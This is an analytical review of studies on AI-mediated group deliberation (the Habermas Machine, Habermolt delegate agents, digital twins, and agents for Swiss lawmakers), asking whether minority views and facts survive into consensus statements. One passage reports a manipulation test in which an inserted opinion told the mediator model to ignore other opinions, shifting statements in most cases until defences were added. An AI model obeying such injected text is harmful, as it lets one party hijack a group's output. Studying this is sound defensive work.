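Letting people criticise a draft probably moves the text towards the minority's view, at least in groups of about five. But nearly all the evidence comes from one project, which measured where a text fell between "for" and "against". That measure cannot show whether the minority's arguments, or a fact like the pharmacist's, reached the final version.

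The Habermas Machine is a mediator named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), report experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Most worked in groups of five, and all deliberation took place through the machine rather than in conversation.

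### From five opinions to one statement

A group took about 15 minutes over each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

1. Each participant privately wrote an opinion of 10 to 200 words, usually with reasons.
2. A language model drafted 16 candidate statements from the opinions.
3. A second, much smaller model predicted how each participant would rank the candidates.
4. A program treated these predicted rankings as votes and picked a winner. The machine repeated the process to produce several statements.
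5. The participants ranked those statements themselves, and the winner became the group's draft.
6. Each participant privately wrote a critique of the draft.
7. The machine wrote new statements from the opinions, the draft and the critiques. The participants ranked these too, then chose between the winning draft and the winning revision.

Both models were versions of Chinchilla, an older Google DeepMind model. The team trained the first on statements that earlier participants had rated highly and the second on those participants' rankings.

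To illustrate the simulated election in step 4, suppose a group from the hospital consultation contains three supporters of closure, one opponent and the pharmacist. The model has drafted three statements: A, "Close the ward because it costs too much"; B, "Close the ward once the cold store has a new home"; and C, "Keep the ward open". The predicted rankings below are invented.

| Participant | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
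|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter 1 | A | B | C |
| Supporter 2 | A | B | C |
| Supporter 3 | B | A | C |
| Opponent | C | B | A |
| Pharmacist | B | C | A |

On first choices alone, A and B would tie with two votes each. The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which compares the statements in pairs. B beats A by 3 votes to 2 and C by 4 to 1, so B wins and the cold store stays in the text. If no statement beats all the others, the method compares chains of wins and rates each chain by its weakest win. Near-identical candidates do not split the vote under this method, which is useful when one model has written all 16 candidates.

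If the small model wrongly predicted that B's third supporter would prefer A, A would win by 3 to 2 and the cold store would disappear from the draft. The election gives a minority no special protection, because any three people who agree can outvote the other two. It helps the minority only if the model has written a statement that includes their point and that some of the majority can accept.

In their 2026 discussion of the machine, Tessler and colleagues write that the simulated election contributed most to people's endorsement of the statements. They also acknowledge that the design did not ensure that the candidate statements were diverse, and that the small model might predict some people's preferences less accurately than others'. Organisers could choose a voting rule that gives minorities more weight, but everyone had an equal vote in the published experiments.

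### Did the critiques improve the statements?

The best-known result compares first drafts by a human mediator and the machine, both written without critiques. The team formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to act as the human mediator. These mediators were not professionals, but they were trained and could earn a bonus for statements that the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

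The evidence on revision comes from three other experiments, with 1,692 people in 349 groups. Participants preferred the revised statement to the first draft in 68%, 64% and 66% of their final choices. They might have preferred it because it came later or because they had put work into it. To check, the team ran a further experiment with 245 people, who all wrote critiques. Some of the new statements came from a machine that had received the critiques and others from one that had not. People ranked the statements informed by critiques more favourably, and the difference remained after adjusting for length.

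This control is close to the fair baseline needed for a comparison with direct summarisation, because both versions came from a second attempt at writing. It shows that the content of the critiques improved the text in the group's view, but not whose critiques made the difference. In the main experiments, about a third of the final choices favoured the first draft, and minorities made up 29% of the divided groups on average. Based on these percentages alone, every minority member could have preferred the first draft. That is unlikely, but ruling it out would require separate results for the minority and the majority.

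### Measuring the minority's influence on the text

Tessler and colleagues separately used embeddings to examine minority influence. Before the discussion, participants rated their agreement with a position such as "Taxes are too high", and the researchers counted those on the less popular side as the minority.

The researchers turned every opinion and group statement into an embedding of 768 numbers. For each question, they also embedded one sentence that agreed with the position and one that rejected it. The line between these two points served as a scale, and the researchers measured how far along it each opinion and statement lay. They then used regression to find the mixture of opinions that best accounted for the statements' positions. With one average for each side, the calculation amounts to

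statement's position = (1 − w) × majority's position + w × minority's position

where w is the minority's weight. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 for keeping the ward to 100 for closing it, the majority's opinions average 80 and the minority's 20.

| Text | Position on the scale | Minority weight |
|---|---|---|
| Average majority opinion | 80 | 0 |
| First draft | 62.6 | 0.29 |
| Revised statement | 58.4 | 0.36 |
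| Text halfway between the two sides | 50 | 0.50 |
| Average minority opinion | 20 | 1 |

The weights of 0.29 and 0.36 are the study's results, but the positions are invented to match them. The first drafts gave minorities a weight of 0.29, equal to their average share of the group. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36, with a standard error of 0.03, so the true weight probably lies between 0.30 and 0.42. The researchers suggest that the first draft appeals mainly to the majority, the minority objects, and the revision moves towards the minority.

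That explanation fits the numbers, but the shift is small. A rise of 0.07 moves the text by 7% of the distance between the two sides. Some of that shift might also come from redrafting rather than from the critiques. The control experiment could separate the two, but the article reports only people's preferences from that experiment, not the minority's weight.

A text can also give the minority a high weight without containing any of its arguments. "The hospital should manage any change carefully" takes no side, so it would probably fall near the middle of the scale and give the minority a weight of about 0.5, which is more than the average revised statement gives. A text that set out both sides' reasons in full might give the minority the same weight.

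The pharmacist's fact would barely change a statement's position on the scale. Mentioning the cold store makes little difference to whether a statement favours closure, and the calculation ignores everything in the embedding except the position on that one line. The scale is also an imprecise measure of stance. The positions of people's written opinions had a correlation of 0.64 with their own ratings, and so accounted for 41% of the variation. The reported weights are averages over many groups, so they may not hold for a particular coalition. In their 2026 discussion, Tessler and colleagues call the measure imperfect because common ground often involves new ideas that are not a mixture of the original opinions.

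Vagueness does not seem to win people over reliably, though. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) measured how much readers would disagree about what a proposal allows in particular cases in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*. They expected ambiguous proposals to attract broader support, but found no such relationship in existing data from public discussions. Ambiguity seemed to weaken strong agreement without converting opponents. Language models stood in for readers, so the scores only approximate how people would interpret the proposals.

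### What readers found in the statements

Readers can recognise an argument that an embedding might miss. In the comparison with human mediators, 155 people from outside the groups judged the statements. They rated the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's perspective than the mediators'. The ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements included the minority's view or summarised the opinions fairly.

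This result weakens any claim that the machine is better than a person at including minorities. It leaves open whether critiques help, because the raters judged statements from the experiment without a critique round. In a more useful test, outside readers would compare the first draft and the revision with the minority's opinions and identify which arguments appear in each. They could also look for facts that only one participant had supplied. The article reports no such test.

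A revision may change little, as in a session described in *Habermas Machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong. Five people discussed compulsory voting. The machine's first statement mentioned some benefits but mostly opposed compulsion. It also proposed encouraging turnout by other means, which no participant had suggested. The revised statements changed only minor details. Four people ended up opposing fines for not voting, while the fifth still disagreed. The dissenter had dropped out before the revision, so the machine may have had no objection from them to work with. A single session cannot show what usually happens, but this one shows that the procedure depends on the minority staying to object.

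### Opinions moved too

A minority view can also become rarer because the people who held it change their minds. To measure this, the team compared "group agreement", the gap between the percentages on each side of a question, before and after the discussion. A group split four to one has a group agreement of 80 − 20 = 60 percentage points, and one split three to two has 20.

| Experiment | Average change in group agreement |
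|---|---|
| First main experiment | +8.6 points |
| Second main experiment | +9.3 points |
| Third main experiment | +5.9 points |
| People rated one another's opinions, without a mediator | −0.5 points |

In a group of five, one person moving to the larger side adds 40 points, so an average rise of 8 points equals about one such move in every five discussions. In the first experiment, the share of discussions where everyone was on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

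The initial majority grew more often (in 29 to 32% of discussions) than the minority did (20 to 26%). The team tested whether people had moved towards the majority because most of the statements they read leaned that way, and found no significant relationship. In surveys after each question, people reported no change of view 60.3% of the time and a move towards the group's opinion 30.1% of the time. In the 2026 discussion, Tessler and colleagues add that participants almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view.

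Some minority positions gained enough support to become majorities. In a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to reflect the UK population, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Support for encouraging national pride rose from 42% to 57%, although the statistical evidence for that change was weaker. Opinions on Brexit did not move. These results are evidence against a simple pull towards whatever most people already think, but the assembly had no comparison group without mediation. It also left out the expert testimony that citizens' assemblies usually include, so it mainly tested how people's existing views combine.

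The 372 people who worked without a mediator read and rated one another's opinions but did not discuss them, which is a much weaker alternative than discussion. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) found that group discussion narrowed the gap between the most extreme opinions in all three of its conditions. The gap narrowed most, by 0.56 on the study's scale, among people who had first reflected on their views with an AI's help, and least, by 0.37, in another condition. People can therefore converge without an AI mediator writing a statement for them. In an exploratory analysis of Tessler and colleagues' own data, opinions also converged in the rounds where the human mediator's statement won.

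Whether convergence is good for a consultation depends on why it happens, which the numbers would not show. The group has learned something if the pharmacist's critique persuades supporters of closure to wait until there is another place for the medicines. But opponents may also stop objecting because the output of an apparently impartial machine presents a position as shared, and the board then loses information about their opposition.

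Participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements. MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarises a response by Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg, who suspect that perceived objectivity influenced people's evaluations. Participants may have trusted the system without understanding the choices behind it, such as the ranking method. Showing people the same statements under different labels would help measure any such influence.

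### Being heard and being spoken for

A mediator that paraphrases a dissenter's view may protect them from pressure, but can also make their contribution easier to dismiss. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) tested this with 96 people in South Korea, in groups of three senior members and one junior member who held the minority view. In one version, an AI posted its own arguments against the majority view. In the other, the junior member wrote to the AI privately, and the AI paraphrased the message for the group, mixing it with its own counterarguments to hide who had written it.

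The private channel increased the junior members' participation but reduced their satisfaction and sense of safety. The seniors discounted messages they believed came from a machine, so the juniors felt ignored even after the AI passed on their views. Juniors were more satisfied when the AI made its own arguments. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), which discusses the same two designs, warns that relaying people's views can weaken their sense of ownership.

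In the Habermas Machine, by contrast, every participant uses the same private channel and nobody outranks anyone else. In the surveys, most participants felt they had influenced the outcome. The Korean results are more relevant to a hospital, where a pharmacist may object to a plan that senior managers support. There, a sentence about the cold store might have more effect if the draft attributed it to the pharmacy.

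### From five people to a hundred

One person is 20% of a group of five, a much larger share than the pharmacist (1%) or the nine people who want a delay (9%) have in the full consultation. If the hospital divided its hundred respondents at random into 20 groups of five, 19 of the groups would not include the pharmacist and would criticise their drafts without knowing about the cold store.

The questions would also have to change. The experiments asked people to agree or disagree with a position, but a consultation may bring in proposals that fit neither side. The request for a delay might count as support for closure, opposition to it or neither. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) also reviews the arguments of some critics who doubt that deliberation should aim for consensus.

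For larger groups, Tessler and colleagues propose working in layers. A thousand people would form 100 tables of ten, and each table would agree on a statement. The machine would then look for common ground among the statements from ten tables at a time, and finally among the ten results. Participants could inspect the statements at every level, which would make it easier to trace where a view was lost.

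For the hospital, ten tables of ten would be enough. The pharmacist could get the cold store into one table's statement, but the machine would then combine it with nine statements that omit it. The fact would be rare again, and the machine may well drop it when searching for common ground. The pharmacist would need another chance to object at the second level. Tessler and colleagues have not tested the layered procedure, and they warn that seeking endorsement from large groups could produce short, bland statements.

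### Results with other models

No independent team appears to have repeated the main experiments with groups of people. Later studies use parts of the procedure but replace the participants or measure success differently.

Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, ran a version of the Habermas Machine with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They took three questions and the participants' opinions from the original data and used the model to simulate one round of critiques. To judge a statement, they gave the same model one participant's opinion and measured the statement's perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns the text a lower probability. They repeated this for every participant and kept the highest perplexity, so a low score means that even the least well represented person's opinion fits the statement fairly well.

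| Method | Perplexity for the worst-off participant (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Original Habermas Machine | 15.69 |
| Llama version with simulated critiques | 9.67 |
| Best of four drafts, without critiques | 6.35 |
| Beam search | 2.87 |

Beam search builds a statement one token at a time and keeps the partial versions that best fit the worst-off participant. Focusing on that person is an advantage over using an average weight. But these scores do not show that critiques are useless, because the researchers used the same measure to select the best of the four drafts, guide the beam search and make the final comparison. The original statements also came from a different model, and Llama may assign lower probabilities to another model's style, whatever the content. In a separate test, a similar score had a fairly low correlation with people's own ratings.

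*From Divergence to Consensus* (2025) had ChatGPT 4.0, Mistral Large 2 and Jamba revise proposals in response to users' feedback. ChatGPT's proposals started closer to the users' opinions and reached consensus sooner than those of the other two models, which needed four or five rounds. But the study measured consensus by cosine similarity, which can be high even for opposing statements, and the paper acknowledges that this may not fully capture whether people agree.

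Newer models may handle critiques better than Chinchilla did, but greater general ability did not help with every part of the task in 2024. When Tessler and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to predict people's rankings from their opinions, it did worse than a small model they had trained for that purpose. Current models are far more capable, so the result may no longer hold. A new trial would need to compare them with real participants and record separately what the minority wrote, what the revision kept, and whether the minority recognised it as their view.

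Participants would have the same work even with a much better model. Low and colleagues point out that people must still read, write and return as a discussion develops, so their attention limits how many rounds a group can complete. The pharmacist can get the cold store back into the draft only by opening it, noticing the omission and finding time to object.

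## Do statements refined by AI delegates represent people better than one model call?

Nobody appears to have shown that iteration by AI delegates represents minorities better than one well-instructed model call, although a delegate could read the draft on the pharmacist's behalf, notice that the cold store is missing and object. On a public platform called Habermolt, two model judges preferred the delegates' statements to those of a simple baseline, and in a separate experiment people were more satisfied with delegates than with a single model. Neither result shows how minorities fared. Delegates also lose some of the differences between people before they start working on a shared text.

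### How Habermolt turns a person into a vote

Low and colleagues built Habermolt and put it online, where it had hosted 140 deliberations, 159 agents and 2,404 opinions by the time of their report. It has no fixed rounds or groups. An agent takes part as follows:

1. It interviews its user and saves what it learns in a free-text memory, which it carries into every deliberation.
2. When it joins a deliberation, it writes an opinion of two to four sentences on the user's behalf. It can do this from memory alone, without contacting the user, or after an interview on the topic.
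3. It reads everyone's opinions and may propose a consensus statement if it judges that an important position is missing.
4. It ranks all the proposed statements by how well they fit its user's values.
5. The platform combines the rankings with the Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine also uses, and displays the winner.

When an agent proposes a new statement, the platform places it in the middle of every other agent's ranking until those agents next check in. Users can edit their agent's memory, opinions, rankings and statements at any time, and the platform then recalculates the winner.

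In the hospital case, the pharmacist's agent could propose a statement about the cold store. However, the agent is prompted at this step to capture "COMMON GROUND across all perspectives", which is poorly suited to adding a missing position. The statement would then also need high rankings from agents whose users have never heard of the cold store.

### Ten ways to write one statement

For each of ten deliberations from the platform, Low and colleagues used ten methods to produce statements from the same opinions and profiles. GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged, for each agent, whether a statement represented that agent's user better than one from a baseline model call. They also rated how far a policymaker could act on the statement, from 1 (a bare principle) through 3 (a concrete proposal missing an important detail) to 5 (text that reads like legislation).

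| Method | Win rate, GPT | Win rate, Claude | Actionability, GPT | Actionability, Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call, baseline | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| One call, "be specific" | 0.26 | 0.87 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| One call, strongest position | 0.42 | 0.71 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Habermolt's live process | 0.62 | 0.93 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Habermolt's rankings, counted differently | 0.57 | 0.88 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
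| Model writes 15 varied drafts, agents rank them | 0.24 | 0.36 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Model writes drafts with strong positions, agents rank them | 0.14 | 0.23 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Agents write from their own user's view, then rank | 0.20 | 0.37 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Same drafts, a judge picks the most acceptable of the top three | 0.23 | 0.42 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Same drafts, the most disagreeable one wins | 0.13 | 0.11 | 1.9 | 1.2 |

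Habermolt's live process beat the baseline in 62% of decisive comparisons with one judge and 93% with the other. The only other method that beat the baseline with both judges was a recount of the same rankings. The result is encouraging, but it rests on only ten deliberations, and all the verdicts within a deliberation concern the same pair of statements.

The baseline was also weak. Its prompt told the model to state the position that the majority would actively endorse, without hedging or listing both sides. In the hospital case, a model following those instructions would have to leave out the twenty opponents. None of the three single-call prompts asked for a record of disagreement or for points that only one person had raised. The "strongest position" prompt came closest, since it asked for a view that a substantial minority or slim majority held passionately.

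A win rate works like a majority vote, so it doesn't show separately how well minorities are represented. With a win rate of 0.62, the baseline still won 38% of the decisive comparisons, and those could include every comparison made for a minority member.

The recount used a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates the strength of each statement from all the pairwise preferences that the rankings imply. The results hardly changed, so the live process's advantage probably depended less on the voting rule than on the statements on offer. Telling agents to start from their own user's viewpoint made the drafts two to three times as diverse, but the winners lost to the baseline with both judges. Extra time and extra attempts may also have contributed to the live process's advantage, because its statements had accumulated over weeks, whereas the other methods generated theirs for the test.

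### Agreeable or usable

Low and colleagues conclude that representativeness and actionability conflict. Trying to please every agent favours generic language, because committing to a particular actor, method or deadline will put some of them off. In *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* (Low and Duys), two of the platform's builders compare their process to a popularity contest, which can produce bland, unobjectionable statements that nobody can use.

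The live process scored 2.2 and 1.5 for actionability. A statement at level 2 names a kind of action but not who should take it, as in "AI systems should be transparent and accountable". The "be specific" prompt raised the scores to 3.9 and 2.9, but how much it reduces representativeness depends on the judge. The win rate falls from 0.62 to 0.26 with GPT as the judge, but only from 0.93 to 0.87 with Claude. An official who trusted Claude's judgments could therefore nearly double actionability with little loss of representativeness. The trade-off is plausible, but the two judges disagree too much to establish its size. Low and colleagues suggest rewriting the live winner to make it more specific, which could combine the advantages of both methods.

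A more specific statement would not necessarily help the pharmacist. The prompt was to state the most specific position the majority supports, such as closing the ward by a certain date. Ninety-nine respondents know nothing about the cold store, so following the prompt would not lead a model to include it.

### What an agent loses before the vote

These win rates measure how well a statement matches what an agent has written about its user. If the agent has replaced an unusual view with a common one, a statement can match what the agent wrote and still misrepresent the user.

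Habermolt's opinions show signs of this homogenisation. The average cosine similarity between opinions in the same deliberation was 0.745 when agents wrote from memory alone and 0.649 after topic interviews. In the most extreme case, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Agents that users ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, wrote opinions that were just as similar (0.747), so the habits of one model probably do not explain the pattern. Agents with more stored text wrote opinions that were, if anything, slightly more similar to the others.

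The comparison with interviews is uncertain because it sets only 33 interview-based opinions against 766 written from memory. People who complete an interview on a topic may also have more distinctive views about it. Still, an interview could matter in a case like the pharmacist's. From a general chat, the agent might learn only that the pharmacist works in a hospital and worries about cuts, while a question about closing the ward could bring up the cold store.

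The prompt's wording may cause some of the loss. Under it, the agent must open with a clear claim, avoid phrases such as "however" and never present both sides. Users who corrected their agents often restored what these rules remove. One changed the description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure, and another changed "always expose" to "generally expose", with narrow exceptions for national security. Others added a second position the agent had left out. The rules were meant to prevent bland opinions, but they seem to have made some users sound more certain than they were.

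Few people make such corrections, and of 91 users whose Habermolt-hosted agents had submitted an opinion, only 8 had ever revised one. A successful correction updates the agent's memory for future deliberations but doesn't fix similar errors in past ones, so a busy agent creates more work for its user. The platform's weekly email highlights the action that a model rates most likely to misrepresent the user, but the builders found it hard to get people to return. Low and Duys warn that without corrections an agent stops representing its user and instead reflects the company that built its model.

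Tests of digital twins, models that imitate particular people from data about them, point the same way:

- *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a set of 19 preregistered studies in which the correlation between twins' answers and those of the people they imitated averaged about 0.2. The twins also varied less than the people did.
- In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), twins' answers were less spread out than people's in 154 of 164 cases. Twins with a full profile were closer to the same model with no profile (an average difference of 0.175) than to the real people (0.252).
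- *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (2025) compared answers about distrust of the health-care system. The twins rarely chose extreme options and reproduced minority groups' attitudes poorly.

These studies used survey answers, so an agent that has just interviewed its user on the topic may do better. Some people may also get better delegates than others. In a Brazilian experiment by Gudiño-Rosero, models correctly predicted about 70 to 77% of people's choices between two policies, where guessing would get 50%. Predictions were more accurate for liberal and college-educated participants. The models, which included GPT-3.5 Turbo, are now old.

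### When is a delegate good enough?

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, argue that a delegate represents a person well if the group reaches an equivalent outcome with the delegate as it would with the person, even if the delegate doesn't copy the person's words. They trained models on opinions and critiques from a consensus-finding experiment and report that training such representatives is feasible.

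Their measure compares the expected value of the outcome to each participant in the two cases:

error = the largest gap between outcomes with the real people and outcomes with their delegates, across all the procedures and ways of valuing outcomes considered

The definition sensibly ignores style. If the pharmacist writes two angry paragraphs about the cold store and the agent writes one dry sentence, the agent does its job as long as the hospital still moves the medicines first.

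But the result depends on the procedures in the test. If the board follows the majority, the ward will close no matter what the pharmacist's agent writes, so an agent that omits the cold store gets the same outcome as the pharmacist and has an error of zero. To detect the omission, the test must include a procedure in which one person's information can change the outcome, such as one that lets a single objection reopen the draft.

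### What people thought of their own delegates

Low and colleagues relied on model judges, but Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, asked people. Their 746 American participants each tried three ways of dividing a budget between four AI safety priorities. The other four members of each group were invented people played by models.

| Process | What happened | Average satisfaction, out of 10 |
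|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | The participant argued with four agents | 7.6 |
| Delegate agent | An agent interviewed the participant, then argued for them | 6.9 |
| Single model | One model interviewed the participant, read four mock interviews and wrote the budget | 6.1 |

Both the delegates and the single model interviewed participants, so the interview alone cannot explain the preference for delegates. Participants also rated the delegate process as fairer than the single model and about as fair as direct discussion. The delegates read one another's messages, and a separate model revised the budget after each round, so the process combines delegation with open discussion among agents.

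The paper's headline result is that delegates closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single model and direct discussion. That figure matches the questionnaire participants completed after each process, in which delegates scored 0.26 standard deviations above the single model and direct discussion scored 0.38 above it. The same calculation gives about 58% for the direct comparison in the table (0.33 out of 0.57) and 40% for ratings during the process (0.08 out of 0.20). Delegates did better than the single model on every measure, but how close they came to direct discussion is less certain.

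People may also enjoy watching an agent argue for them, even if this doesn't change the outcome. The study did not test whether delegates brought minority views into the final budget. Each group had only one real person, so the study also could not show how real majorities and minorities would fare in the same group. Some participants felt accurately represented, while one wrote that their agent had been "steamrolled".

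To study influence, Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 deliberations in which models played the people as well as the delegates. They measured how close the final budget was to each simulated person's own:

similarity = 100 − half the sum of the differences between the two budgets

If a person wants a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group settles on 25 for each, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15. Half their sum is 20, so the similarity is 80.

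Agents instructed to write longer messages, cooperate less or state preferences in numbers had more influence, as did agents that spoke later. Claude Opus 5 had more influence than the other four models tested, and Mistral Large had less. A pharmacist who asks for a brief, polite agent could therefore have less influence than someone with a talkative one, even if the pharmacist has more important information.

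Manipulation is a related risk. In another part of his dissertation, Gudiño-Rosero replaced one opinion in a group with a text designed to steer the consensus statement, such as an instruction to ignore the other opinions. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, this changed the statement's overall stance in 57.9% of cases. A set of defences reduced this to 20.2%. A single model call is also vulnerable to such texts, but a platform that accepts text from strangers' agents has to expect them.

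Anthis and colleagues switched to budgets after an earlier experiment with written policies, in which the simulated people were so easily satisfied that all 1,000 deliberations ended at the earliest possible round. When models score prose on people's behalf, high scores may therefore reflect easy approval rather than good representation.

### Five rounds with Swiss lawmakers' agents

Gudiño-Rosero's Swiss study is closer to a consultation than the budget experiment is, because its agents try to improve a short text over several rounds. It also measures faction coverage instead of a win rate. It covers twelve projects that went to a popular vote between 2024 and 2026, and 138 lawmakers from six parties.

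Each agent draws on its lawmaker's votes and speeches from 2003 to 2023, organised by policy, vote and affected group. It writes a position on the new project, and this position must match the lawmaker's real vote. A mediator model then drafts four party statements of at most 200 tokens each. The agents write what each draft gets right, omits or distorts, and add a one-sentence verdict. The mediator uses the draft with the highest average rating and the agents' feedback to write four more drafts. This continues for five rounds, and the agents never read one another's messages.

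A program converts each verdict into a rating by comparing its embedding with those of five fixed sentences. The similarities below are invented.

| Fixed sentence | Rating | Similarity to the verdict | Amount above the lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's very unlikely that I would agree with this." | 1 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| "I probably wouldn't agree with this." | 2 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| "I'm not sure whether I would agree with this." | 3 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
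| "I would probably agree with this." | 4 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| "It's very likely that I would agree with this." | 5 | 0.68 | 0.08 |

The final rating is an average weighted by the last column: (2 × 0.02 + 3 × 0.04 + 4 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.08) / 0.24 = 4.0. A faction counts as covered if its mean rating is at least 3.75. The method avoids models' tendency to choose the middle of a scale, but it magnifies small differences. If the similarity to "I probably wouldn't agree with this" rose from 0.62 to 0.66, the rating would fall to 3.71, just below the threshold. Such errors could plausibly occur because embeddings sometimes barely distinguish a sentence from its negation.

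### Results by party

The main comparison is with each party's press release on the same project. The first results column counts the projects on which the mediator's drafts covered more factions after five rounds, with the whole 95% confidence interval above zero. For the next column, a model rated the press releases using the lawmakers' speeches instead of their earlier records. The last column gives the correlation between the speech-based and record-based ratings.

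| Party | Clear improvement | Clear improvement, speeches used for press releases | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats | 10 of 12 | 7 of 9 | 0.68 |
| Greens | 9 of 12 | 7 of 8 | 0.54 |
| The Centre | 9 of 10 | 6 of 7 | 0.25 |
| FDP.The Liberals | 9 of 10 | 3 of 7 | 0.43 |
| Swiss People's Party | 7 of 11 | 5 of 8 | 0.22 |
| Evangelical People's Party | 3 of 7 | 1 of 3 | Not reported |

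The statements did better in 47 of 62 cases in the first comparison, despite their length limit. Gudiño-Rosero says the advantage was strongest on the left and in the centre. The Centre had one of the best results, but its correlation was only 0.25, so its agents' approval is weak evidence about its lawmakers. The Liberals' result fell from 9 of 10 to 3 of 7 when speeches replaced the earlier records, although the two comparisons do not cover the same projects. A model, not the lawmakers, rated the statements in both comparisons.

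Gudiño-Rosero suggests that conservative views may vary more, or that conservatives' speeches may more often describe the world than call for action, which makes their positions harder to extract. Bias in the models' training could also contribute. Whatever the cause, officials who used one delegate system for everyone could serve some parties' supporters better than others.

Press releases are also an unusual benchmark, because parties write them to persuade voters and project unity, not to list internal differences. Unlike the press officers, the mediator received feedback from the same agents that later scored its work. With that advantage, it should win often even if it represents people no better than a press officer does.

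The Centre's texts on a proposed climate fund show that a statement can cover more themes yet tell voters less about the money involved. The press release puts the cost at up to 9.5 billion francs a year and mentions 600 million already spent on biodiversity. The mediator's statement adds concerns about duplicated funding, pressure on the cantons and excessive centralisation, but it contains no figures and omits biodiversity. Neither text shows whether any of the party's lawmakers disagreed.

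### Did the rounds themselves help?

The way to test whether iteration helps is to compare the first round with the fifth. The mediator writes its first drafts from the agents' positions, before it receives any feedback. First-round coverage is the average over four of these drafts, so it is a good estimate of what a single model call would achieve.

The press release drops out of this comparison because its coverage stays the same:

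(fifth-round coverage − press release) − (first-round coverage − press release) = fifth-round coverage − first-round coverage

Suppose a press release covers 25% of factions and the mediator's drafts cover 50% in both rounds. The drafts have an advantage of 25 percentage points, but none of it comes from the feedback. If the drafts' coverage instead rose from 25% to 50% between the rounds, the final advantage would be the same, but all of it would come from revision.

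In the dissertation, Gudiño-Rosero plots the results for each round but does not state the average change from the first to the fifth. The count of successes after five rounds therefore shows that the whole system beat press releases, but not that repeated feedback improved the statements. The data are well suited to testing the effect of feedback because the agents' positions stay fixed.

The study also compared three ways of organising the agents. The central design uses one mediator for the whole party. In the hierarchical design, each faction has its own mediator, and a party mediator combines the factions' statements. The peer-to-peer design has no mediator, so every agent proposes a statement and the statement with the highest average rating wins.

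The hierarchical design covered more factions than the central one for the Greens and The Centre, but fewer for the other parties tested. A small faction gets its own text in this design, but the final merge can still remove its points. The peer-to-peer design did worse than the central one for all three parties it was tested on. In Habermolt, by contrast, statements written by agents beat those from a central model. The two studies used different measures, and Habermolt's agents had weeks to add candidate statements, so the results do not settle whether agents or a central model should write the drafts.

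### Simulating people who are not in the room

Some groups have no delegate because nobody from them took part. Fulay and Roy (2025) tried to fill such gaps in *The Empty Chair*, at an assembly of 19 students on campus sustainability. Their tool transcribed what each discussion group said, used GPT-4o to invent three people whom the decisions might affect, and wrote objections and questions for them. These characters did not speak for any particular person, so they were not delegate agents as defined here.

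The students found that the tool started discussions of missing perspectives, and rated it higher for this (6.16) than for the usefulness of its questions (5.42). An invented shop owner led two groups to ask the expert panel about costs for small businesses. But the students left out most of the generated questions, and some called them too general or repetitive. This may be partly because the prompt asked for questions that were "relatively general, not too specific to the background of the stakeholder". The study had no control group, and the researchers did not ask real shop owners or university staff whether the characters represented them.

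One student valued the perspective of an invented facilities worker because such workers know where waste occurs. A real worker would know this about the campus, but the character had only the transcript, a short description and whatever the model had learned in training. An invented pharmacist might ask where the medicines would go, which could prompt the hospital to check, but could not report that the ward has the only cold store. Another student worried that such characters could become a poor substitute for bringing in people with different views.

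### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

*AGORA* (2026), a study of simulated public meetings on transit planning, provides a useful model for a fairer test. It ran matched pairs under the same conditions, one with critiques and revisions and the other with the starting plan left unchanged. The paper notes that this measures the effect of the whole package, including the extra search for better plans. A test of delegates needs further versions to separate those effects. With the Swiss study's five rounds of four drafts, it could look like this:

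| Version | What comparing it with the row above would measure |
|---|---|
| One draft from one model call | – |
| Twenty drafts without feedback, from which the agents choose | The value of having more drafts to choose from |
| Twenty drafts over five rounds, with the agents' feedback | The value of feedback from delegates |
| Twenty drafts over five rounds, with the people's own feedback | What changes when people speak for themselves |

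All four versions would need the same drafting model, length limit and instructions, including an instruction to report disagreements and important facts that only one person raised. The final ratings should come from the people who wrote the opinions, not from agents that choose or give feedback. The researchers should report minority members' ratings separately and check whether particular facts from specialised contributions still appear in the texts.

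The drafting model should also have the same information about each person in every version. Habermolt's agents ranked statements using their users' profiles as well as their opinions, while the single call received only the opinions. If the pharmacist mentioned the cold store in an interview but not in a written comment, a delegate could raise it and a single call could not. The delegate version would then do better because somebody had asked the pharmacist a better question, which a hospital could add to its consultation form without using any agents.

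## Does open discussion among AI agents preserve disagreement?

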